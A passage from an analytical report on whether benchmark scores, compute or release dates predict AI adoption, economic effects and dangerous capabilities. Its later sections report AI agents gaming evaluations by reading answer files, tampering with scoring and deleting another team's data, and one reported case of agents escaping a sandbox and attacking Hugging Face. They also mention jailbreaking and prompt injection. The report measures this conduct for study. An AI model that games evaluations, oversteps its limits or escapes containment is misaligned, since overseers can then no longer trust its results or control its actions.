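A benchmark supplies all the information when it measures m, so s is 1. Suppose s and a are both 0.7 with real users, and u is 0.3. Raising m from 60% to 85% then raises users' success from 51% to 59%. The 25-point gap between the models shrinks to about 9 points, as it did for the *ChatBench* users who went straight to the chatbot. These values are invented, but they show that a large gap can shrink this much even when users don't ignore the model most of the time.

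In translation, s and a are probably both high, because the user can supply the whole text and submit most of the model's draft. The same was true of the messages to employers, where people's final versions were very close to the model's wording. In the medical trial, both values were low because users left out symptoms and often failed to pick out the correct suggestion. Experienced developers had a high u because they could already do the work well. They also spent time prompting the model and checking its output, which the formula leaves out.

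With the same invented values, the formula implies that grades for assisted work in Merali's consulting trial would rise by 0.17 points for each tenfold increase in compute, about a third as fast as grades for the model's own work. That increase is within the trial's 95% interval for assisted work, so the trial does not rule out a small benefit from stronger models.

If s and a stay about the same from one model to the next, a forecaster can estimate them in one user study and use them to adjust later benchmark scores. But s and a can differ between models. In the medical trial, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. These differences were small. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter. A model that learned to interview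 its users would raise s, so their results could improve even if its exam scores did not.

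## Forecasting adoption, spending and economic effects

A useful model has little wider economic effect until people choose it, pay for it and change how they work. Forecasters may want to predict which models buyers choose, how much people use AI in total, or what happens to output and jobs. Benchmark scores are most likely to predict buyers' choices, because many models compete at the same time and their scores differ. Forecasts of total use and employment are harder to test, because an economy has only one value of each in any month.

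### How buyers respond to price

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection and pay by the token. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by employees of OpenRouter and of one of its investors, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use. Across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use.

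Buyers may still respond to price. Better models tend to cost more, so a comparison across models mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality. Economists measure the response to price with an elasticity, the percentage change in use when price rises by 1%. Estimates from OpenRouter data vary widely because researchers compared different things.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Price elasticity |
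|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | −0.05 to −0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Open models and the companies running them, on the same date | −0.55 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Companies running the same open model, on the same day | −1.11 |
| Lisk | Groups of one developer's models, over 27 weeks | −0.78 |

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the −1.11 by holding the model fixed, so that differences in quality could not hide the effect of price. Some of the measured response to price may come from OpenRouter's software, which uses price to help pick a provider for users who haven't chosen one. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, controlled for each model's Chatbot Arena rating and whether it was the newest in its series. Lisk had to assume a size for the market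 outside OpenRouter, and assuming a smaller one changes the estimate from −0.78 to −1.10.

The difference matters for forecasts of spending. If the elasticity is −0.06, a 10% price cut reduces spending by about 9%. If it is −1.11, the same cut raises spending by about 1%. Demirer and colleagues expect the response of the whole market to be much weaker than −1.11, because a cheaper provider takes much of its added demand from rivals.

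Price can also change how much a model is used when its capability stays the same. OpenAI discounted two of its new models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use on its platform rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna during the discount, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at list price. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI also cut Luna's list price by 80% and Terra's by 20% on 30 July. Forecasts based only on the models' benchmark scores and release dates would have missed these increases.

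### Whether benchmark scores predict price and use

Demirer and colleagues related the prices of 152 models to the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis builds from eight benchmarks. Each extra point on the index was associated with a 3.9% higher price, but the index alone explained only 10% of the variation in log prices. Whether a model was open mattered far more, as open models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same score.

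The same analysis partly tests whether scores predict price beyond what release date does. Demirer and colleagues also controlled for broad bands of model age, openness, reasoning and the length of text a model can take in. Each additional point on the index was still associated with a 4.0% higher price, or 5.2% when they added the developer's identity as a control. Scores therefore contain information about price that a model's approximate age does not. But sellers set prices, so this is evidence of what developers think they can charge, and only indirectly of what buyers want.

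Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how use itself varies with benchmark scores. They took the tokens that each model processed on OpenRouter in July 2025 and fitted the formula

log(tokens) = constant + a × log(price) + b × openness + weighted benchmark scores

The formula accounted for 9% of the variation across 264 models when it used only price and openness. It accounted for 36% with four benchmarks added, but only 127 models had all four scores. Because the samples differ, the increase can't all be attributed to the benchmarks.

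As in observational scaling laws, the weights on individual benchmarks are hard to interpret because the scores are closely correlated. A score one standard deviation higher on MMLU-Pro was associated with about three times as much use, while the same advantage on the mathematics test AIME was associated with 71% less. The sum of the four weights is more meaningful. A model that scored one standard deviation higher on all four benchmarks had nearly five times as much use as another with the same price and openness.

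Nagle and Yue stress that this figure is a correlation. They had no measure of marketing, and a developer that spends heavily on training may also spend heavily on promotion. They also did not know which models were the defaults in popular applications. They collected release dates but left them out of the formula. Newer models score higher and may attract use because they are new, so release date could account for some of the fivefold difference.

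### When capability and revenue part

Open models show that revenue can differ widely from what benchmark scores suggest. Between May and September 2025, they averaged about 90% of closed models' performance on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, at 16% of the price. They processed 21% of OpenRouter's tokens but earned only 4% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million, while models from DeepSeek, the highest-earning developer of open models, brought in $76,000.

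In one of Nagle and Yue's examples, the open model Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and GPT-4.1 scored 67%. Qwen also did better on a programming test and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 still got far more use. Averaged over four benchmarks, 79% of closed-model tokens came from models that had a cheaper, higher-scoring open alternative.

Nagle and Yue estimate that switching would have saved buyers across the market $24.8 billion in 2025. This is a rough extrapolation from a platform with about 1% of the market, and it counts money spent on benefits the benchmarks didn't measure as savings. They mention switching costs, brand trust and aversion to foreign models as possible reasons buyers don't switch. Lisk's results also suggest that buyers treat open and closed models as separate markets. When one product's price rose, demand for other products of the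 same type responded about 15 times as strongly as demand for products of the other type.

The trend in the market depends on whether one counts tokens or money. Demirer and colleagues found that the market leader by tokens changed often. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) instead measures the dollars customers spent on OpenRouter, and finds that concentration among developers rose by 72%.

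### Launches and blind votes

Model launches also offer evidence of how capability affects demand. After its release in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet displaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one-for-one, with little effect on GPT-4o or Gemini. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not a frontier model, seemed to attract new use without taking much from other models.

Demirer and colleagues can attribute these changes to a launch only by assuming that nothing else important happened at the same time. Their graphs cover about 20 days on either side of each release, so they would also include the effect of a rival cutting its price or a large application joining OpenRouter in that period. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and that some users may have switched only because an older model was withdrawn.

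Launch timing may affect adoption independently of a model's absolute score. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. Later groups of users left much faster. The researchers think customers build their systems around the first model that can do a valuable job, and then stay with it. An equally good model released three months later would then attract fewer of them. The early users could also have been keener, which would produce the same pattern.

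*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) removes the influence of brands and defaults by using data from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, which picks each pair of models at random and hides their names until the user has voted. Simultaneous launches don't distort these comparisons much either, since users don't choose which models they see.

When model names were hidden, users' preferences closely followed benchmark scores. Release date and model size also predicted votes, since users favoured newer and larger models on average. Which benchmark best predicted votes depended on the task. Higher scores on coding tests went with more votes in mathematics and programming but fewer in writing and casual conversation. Caoui estimates that better capability accounted for 61% of the average user's gain from new models between July 2024 and July 2025, and 71% of the gain for coding.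 Most of the rest came from tone, readability and formatting.

Benchmark scores therefore seem to be better at predicting which answer people prefer than which model they buy. The comparison is rough, because LMArena's voters are consumers who pay nothing, while OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers. Even consumers who know of a better model may not want it. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after launching the more capable GPT-5 because many users preferred the older model's style.

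### How far use and spending spread

In Lisk's data, weekly use on OpenRouter tripled from 3.2 trillion tokens in August 2025 to 9.9 trillion in February 2026. This growth is a poor estimate of how many businesses have adopted AI, because it combines new customers with more use by existing ones, and AI agents can consume many tokens on a single task.

Demirer and colleagues saw no unusual jump in total use after most major model releases in 2025. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI sold as a fast, cheap coding model. This suggests that better models were not the main cause of week-to-week growth, though new models may still sustain it, since customers need time to find uses for them. A smooth trend gives a forecaster little reason to prefer benchmark scores to the date.

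Most customers don't use the highest-scoring models. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model with an Intelligence Index of 30 in January 2025 and 44 at the end of the year. By then the best model scored above 70, and 90% of tokens came from models at or below about 60. The average score was 51 for models used in programming and 32 for those used in translation. Once a cheap model translates well enough, its users have little reason to switch to a higher-scoring one, so a forecast based on the best model's score can overstate growth in such uses.

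Firms' habits slow the response further. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms still relied on one model for over 90% of their use, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Among consumers, much of the growth is outside work. Caoui cites research by Chatterji and colleagues in which the non-work share of ChatGPT messages rose from 53% to over 70%.

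Forecasts of spending are very sensitive to the curve that a forecaster fits. Nagle and Yue started with survey-based estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which they read as $3.5 billion spent on model access in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Three curves matched both figures exactly:

| Growth curve | Implied spending in all of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | $21.2 billion |
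| Power law | $24.9 billion |
| Exponential | $35.1 billion |

The straight line also implies negative spending in early 2024, so a forecaster can reject it, but neither of the other curves is obviously wrong. The data are uncertain too, because Demirer and colleagues read the same two figures as spending levels at the start and middle of 2025. If those are annual rates, spending in the first half was nearer $3 billion than $8.4 billion. Better benchmark scores would not resolve a disagreement this large about how much was spent.

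### From benchmark progress to exposed jobs

Economists were trying to estimate how AI progress would affect jobs before chatbots became popular. In 2018, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published a method that links progress on AI tests, in fields such as image recognition and translation, to the human abilities each occupation requires. An occupation is more "exposed" if it depends heavily on abilities in which AI is improving.

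Suppose scores rise by 30 points in image recognition and 10 in language. A job that depends 80% on visual ability and 20% on language has an exposure of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26. A job with the opposite mix has an exposure of 14. If language scores then rise by another 40 points, the exposures become 34 and 46, and the order reverses. Release date cannot rank occupations this way, because it is the same for all of them. But the ranking depends on how accurately tests are linked to abilities and abilities to jobs, and progress on a test of image recognition may not carry over to a radiologist's work.

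Exposure also doesn't show whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive, or when people will start using it. In the comparison made with EconEvals, which used simulated time savings instead of benchmark progress, nearly four-fifths of exposed tasks had little or no Claude use. Caoui cites a study of Claude conversations by Handa and colleagues, which found that use was concentrated in writing and software. Task-level exposure can therefore indicate reasonably well where AI could be used and still overestimate how much it has been used.

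Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also cited by Caoui, documented reduced hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations in 2025. This supports using exposure to forecast which jobs change first. It doesn't show that higher benchmark scores caused the decline, because the study compares occupations rather than periods with weaker and stronger models.

### High scores and muted effects

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even the most realistic benchmarks have been poor leading indicators of automation. GDPval seemed the best candidate because experts wrote its tasks. GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after the benchmark's release, yet in February 2026 the economic effects of AI were still muted. The essay attributes this to the need to test models quickly and repeatedly, which favours neatly defined tasks with a clear end over the messier work that makes up most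 jobs.

The essay describes an alternative test, in which AI agents attempted three tasks from Epoch's own work. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but its predictions differed widely from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still needed a complete rewrite after about 40 comments. ChatGPT's browsing agent copied an article into the publishing system but invented the footnotes. The essay estimates a 5–10% chance of AI completing each task by the end of 2026. These are one person's judgments about one job, based on less than an hour of effort per attempt, but the attempts revealed obstacles that a high GDPval score had not.

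One reply is that the argument allows too little time. A company has to learn what a model can do, connect it to its systems, and change its procedures before output rises. Demirer and colleagues similarly suggest that firms may respond little to a price cut at first and much more over several years. If so, the few months between expert-level scores and the essay would be far too short to expect a visible effect.

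The two explanations lead to different predictions. If delay is the main problem, the effects of today's models should keep growing even if no better model appears. If the benchmark misses essential parts of the work, those effects should level off early and grow further only when models can do the missing parts. These predictions are hard to test because models improve every few months. Firms that keep using one old model would come closest to showing what happens when capability stays fixed.

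Another reply is that many early benchmarks were never meant to forecast economic effects. Researchers working on language models in 2016 mostly didn't expect them to do paid work, so they designed cheap, simple tests. Models then improved faster than expected and mastered the tests before they could do the jobs. This explains the poor record of older benchmarks well, but it applies less well to GDPval, which was designed to measure paid work.

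The effects could also arrive late and then grow fast. Suppose AI does a share f of a job instantly, while a person still does the rest at the old speed. If the person spends all the time saved on more of the same work, output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − f)

Automating half of the job doubles output. Going from 90% to 95% also doubles it, because the remaining human work falls from 10% to 5%. The Epoch essay predicts the same shift of bottlenecks, with people moving to the tasks AI still does badly. Scores on a benchmark near saturation could rise only slightly just as the economic effect became large. The formula leaves out checking the output, finding customers and any new tasks that appear, all of which would slow the rise in output.

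### Why rising trends can't settle the comparison

A close fit between the best benchmark score and AI revenue is weak evidence that the score predicts revenue, because other measures that rise over the same years can fit just as well. Suppose the best score in four successive years is 130, 141, 149 and 160, while revenue is $1, $2, $4 and $8 billion. A linear regression of the logarithm of revenue on the score has an R² above 0.99, but using the calendar year instead gives an R² of exactly 1. The number of models on OpenRouter, which grew from 253 to 651 during 2025, might also fit well.

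More frequent data are of limited help in separating the score's effect from the date's. If the best score and the date correlate at 0.98, only about 4% of the variation in the score (1 − 0.98²) is independent of the date. The standard error of the score's separate effect is then about five times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated, so getting the same precision would take about 25 times as many independent observations. Monthly revenue figures are not independent, because each month starts with most of the previous month's customers.

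A change in the pace of AI progress could show whether benchmark scores predict economic effects better than release dates do, because dates always advance at the same rate. The best ECI score began to rise faster in 2024, so growth in revenue or productivity should have sped up afterwards if it follows capability. But nobody knows how long the delay should be, so a forecaster could match an acceleration after one year or three by choosing the delay to fit. With only one change of pace to examine, almost any later acceleration would appear to confirm the link.

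Comparing many models at a single point in time avoids most of this problem. To study buyers' choices, researchers could add release date to Nagle and Yue's formula, which would show whether the heavily used models of July 2025 were the higher-scoring ones or merely the newer ones. To study jobs, they could compare occupations whose relevant benchmarks improved at different speeds, using employment data from after the forecast. They would still have to separate AI's effects on those occupations from other influences, such as interest rates or a fall in demand for software.

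## Forecasting dangerous capabilities

Regulators and developers want to know about dangerous capabilities before anyone misuses them, so they have to rely on tests that stand in for harm, whereas economists can wait for revenue and employment figures. Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model knows or can do in a field such as biology or hacking. Uplift studies can measure how much a model helps people with hazardous work, just as similar studies measure how much it helps consultants and programmers. Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it cheats when it has the chance. Something that predicts the results of one kind of test well may be useless for predicting another's.

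### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. They suspected that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They reduced 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks to the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They found or estimated training compute for 21 of the models.

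The paper measures hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The table shows how closely the models' ranking on WMDP matched their ranking on each predictor. The paper reports these correlations as negative because it counts a lower WMDP score as safer.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
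|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemical security | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the capability score did. With so few models, the 95% intervals for biosecurity are wide, roughly 0.73 to 0.95 for the capability score and 0.78 to 0.97 for compute, so the small differences in the table are weak evidence that either is the better predictor.

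These figures also allow a rough estimate of incremental validity. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.965 between compute and capability among base models, and a similarly strong one among chat models. If it was also 0.965 for the chat models, the correlation between capability and biosecurity knowledge at a fixed level of compute would be

(0.875 − 0.911 × 0.965)/√((1 − 0.911²)(1 − 0.965²)) ≈ −0.04

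For cybersecurity, the same calculation gives 0.24. With about 21 models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the capability score may have added no predictive information beyond compute.

This is the best result for compute among the comparisons with benchmark scores, but the conditions favored compute. The models ranged from Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range of sizes raises any correlation with compute. Today's frontier models probably differ much less in size. The tested models were also open enough for outsiders to work out their compute, which most frontier models are not.

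### Cybersecurity results since 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. General capability scores rose over the same period, but a shared upward trend alone doesn't show that they predict cyber capability better than release date does.

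The pace of this progress has been hard to estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. If models can complete one-hour tasks today, the slower rate implies 2.8-hour tasks in a year and the faster rate implies 5.9-hour tasks. In two years, the forecasts are 8 hours and 34 hours.

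The later models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview also did better on general benchmarks than expected for its release date, so a capability score might have predicted part of the jump. AISI's doubling times can't be used to test this because they describe change over time.

General scores can also miss a model's specific strengths. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but came fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index. The model scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Familiar vulnerabilities could explain much of that drop, but the new tasks may also have been harder. A forecaster would need to know which before using either score to predict attacks on current software.

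Cheating makes these scores even harder to interpret. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, while others read the answer from the evaluation's own files. Cheating raised some models' pass rates as much as fivefold.

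Cheating inflates pass rates by very different amounts in different models, so a fitted curve can't correct for it, and a forecaster who uses raw pass rates is partly predicting how readily models cheat. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. NIST, for example, found it in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, the benchmark on which progress in 2025 exceeded the statistical forecast.

The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, anti-cheating instructions sometimes increased cheating.

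### Two studies of novices in biology

A model's knowledge is less dangerous if the people who want to misuse it can't put it into practice. Two studies published in 2026 tested whether models help novices with biology relevant to biosecurity. Both compared people who had only the internet with people who also had leading models from mid-2025.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
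| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Five hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks |
| Time allowed | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Success without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with models | 5.2% | Over 17% |

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI models, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 participants with models, 4 completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (P = 0.76).

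The secondary results were slightly more favourable to the models. No task showed a significant difference across all participants, though success rates were higher with models on four of the five. The clearest difference was in cell culture, a basic laboratory skill, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps.

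Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely, but there may be no benefit.

Before the trial, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core sequence, but both figures were much too high. The predicted ratio of 2.25 may still have been right, because it falls within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

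Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. If novices answer 5% of questions correctly without models, an odds ratio of 4.16 means they answer about 18% correctly with them, which is about 3.6 times as many. The interval similarly converts to about 2.4 to 5.3. This slightly overlaps the interval from the laboratory trial, so the two results differ less statistically than their headlines suggest.

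On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%. Models working alone often outscored novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, novices with models scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%. The reverse was true on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, though some of the exam's answers were available online.

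Much of the difference between the studies' results comes from the kind of work they tested. A novice answering a question can submit the model's answer, and in the computer-based study people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In a laboratory, a novice has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture in the laboratory trial, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches more than reading about it.

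The earlier formula for assisted work can include this extra step. Suppose a novice succeeds 5% of the time without help, and 12.6% of the time a model provides a correct answer that the novice recognises and uses. Success on a written question is then 0.126 + 0.874 × 0.05, or 17%. If the novice can carry out a correct answer by hand only 30% of the time, the model's contribution falls to 3.8% and overall success to 8.6%. The gain shrinks from 3.4-fold to 1.7-fold, well within the range consistent with the laboratory trial. The 30% is invented, but a forecaster could try to estimate it from similar trials.

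Results also depend on what the control group already has. In one of the computer-based tasks, everyone received the key scientific paper. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned the task from a search for information into a reading exercise. The result is weaker evidence than it appears because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

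Neither study can show whether benchmark scores predict uplift better than compute or release date does, because participants switched freely between several models. Hong and colleagues chose their models for high scores on biology benchmarks, so high scores don't guarantee large uplift in a laboratory. The results are also more than a year old, and later models may give better advice. Uplift outside a study also depends on safeguards. In the computer-based study, where safeguards were on, 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

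### How often models cheat

A model's tendency to misbehave need not follow its capability. The older data from Ren and colleagues were mixed. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated a user's preferred answer (correlation 0.67). They were also somewhat easier to jailbreak, meaning tricks in a prompt could more often get them to produce harmful material. Ease of jailbreaking had a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.43 with capability and 0.09 to 0.23 with training compute.

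The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides much newer data. One of its 17 benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was using.

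| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table are unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5's 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest would score 4%. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be this kind of noise.

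General capability seems to explain some of the range in cheating rates. The leading models are near the top of the table, and the model at the bottom is from Google's line of cheaper, faster models. But models of similar capability can cheat at very different rates. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon had almost identical scores on the older version of FrontierCode. Grok cheated in half of its runs, while none of the Gemini 4 models that Gray Swan tested cheated in more than 19.5%. Among the leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, although Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher on Anthropic's internal capability index.

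Release date doesn't explain the differences either. The two GPT-6.2 models and the two Gemini 4 models in the table came out within a week of each other in November 2026, and their rates ranged from 0.8% to 18.6%. Knowing the developer helps more, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, but Google's models still ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* similarly found no clear tendency in its cybersecurity tests for more capable models to attempt cheating more or less often. It attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them. This is weak evidence on its own because AISI tested only five models (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). With five models, a rank correlation between capability and cheating frequency is statistically significant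 at the 5% level only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed.

Developers can also deliberately lower the rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It credits changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra was also newer and more capable, so a forecaster who looked only at OpenAI's models might conclude that capability itself reduces misbehaviour.

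A model that rarely cheats isn't necessarily safe in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Forecasters may therefore need to measure each kind of misbehaviour separately, even though one general score can predict many kinds of ability.

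How dangerous a model is depends on its propensity to do harmful things as well as its capability. Suppose one model tries to break out of its test environment in 1% of runs and succeeds in 60% of those attempts, while a weaker model tries in 50% of runs and succeeds in 20% of those attempts. In 1,000 runs, the first model would break out 6 times and the second 100 times. A forecast based on capability alone would wrongly rank the first model as more dangerous. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while looking for ways to deceive the scoring system.

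### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning.

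The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before the model exists. Training a 200-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 1.8×10^25 FLOP, so a developer planning this knows that the EU's rules will probably apply. No dangerous-capability score is available at that stage.

A compute figure is also harder to dispute than a test result. Better tools, better prompts or cheating can change a score greatly, but they don't change how many operations went into training. The Commission expects compute estimates to be accurate to within 30%, and disputes about that margin would matter only for models close to the threshold. This advantage depends on access to the developer's records, because outside estimates are far less accurate.

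In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that such thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models have overtaken much larger ones, and letting a model use tools or reason for longer can make it much more capable without adding to the compute that the law counts.

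A fixed compute threshold could quickly become outdated as algorithmic progress lets models with the same capability fall below it. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 1.7×10^24 next year and 2.8×10^23 the year after. At the slower estimate of threefold a year, it will take 1.1×10^24 after two years.

The high correlations that Ren and colleagues found don't refute this objection, because compute can rank models well even when a fixed compute threshold classifies them badly. If every developer becomes six times as efficient, the models released that year can keep the same order, so the correlation between compute and hazardous knowledge stays the same. But the compute needed to reach a dangerous level of knowledge falls to one-sixth of what it was.

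California's higher threshold may already exclude important models. Most Claude models released in 2026 fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model, according to Kaplan's account of their training compute. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still cover these models.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend a narrower use of compute, as an initial filter. They consider it the most suitable metric currently available for this purpose because it correlates with capability and risk, is easy to measure, and is known early. They argue that crossing a threshold should lead to closer examination, but that compute alone should not determine which precautions a developer must take. Other measures can supplement it.

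This defence answers the complaint that compute measures risk poorly, because a filter is still useful if some harmless models are tested unnecessarily. It deals less well with efficient models. Missing a dangerous model is the most serious mistake a filter can make, and algorithmic progress makes this more common each year unless lawmakers lower the threshold. A lower threshold covers more developers, many of whose models are harmless. Hooker recommends thresholds that adjust over time, combined with an index of other measures of risk.

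### Adding capability criteria

The EU AI Act already allows for criteria other than training compute. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It must consider the model's benchmark results, its ability to learn new tasks, the tools it can use and its number of users, among other criteria. The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model.

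Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, the amount of testing a model needs depends partly on its benchmark scores. Developers who sign the code can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model similar to one they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks.

Capability criteria would cover many of the efficient models that compute thresholds miss. However, a developer could avoid some duties by testing a model with poor tools or too little computing time. Regulators would have to specify the test set-up, check for cheating and replace benchmarks as they became saturated. The criteria would also apply only after training, when a developer has already spent the money and someone could steal the model. Regulators could still use compute to decide who has to prepare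 for testing, then use scores to decide what precautions each model needs.

Regulators who relied on general scores would also overlook some specialised models. A model trained only on biological sequences might be dangerous even if it couldn't answer any questions on an ordinary language benchmark. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold for such models of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. Algorithmic progress would make that threshold less reliable too, so regulators would eventually need tests designed for biological models.

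## Checking whether a forecast can be trusted

A formula that links benchmark scores to real-world impact can fit the data on past AI models closely and still predict the next model's impact poorly. The usual causes leave signs in the data, which a forecaster can check for before relying on the formula.

### A shared time trend

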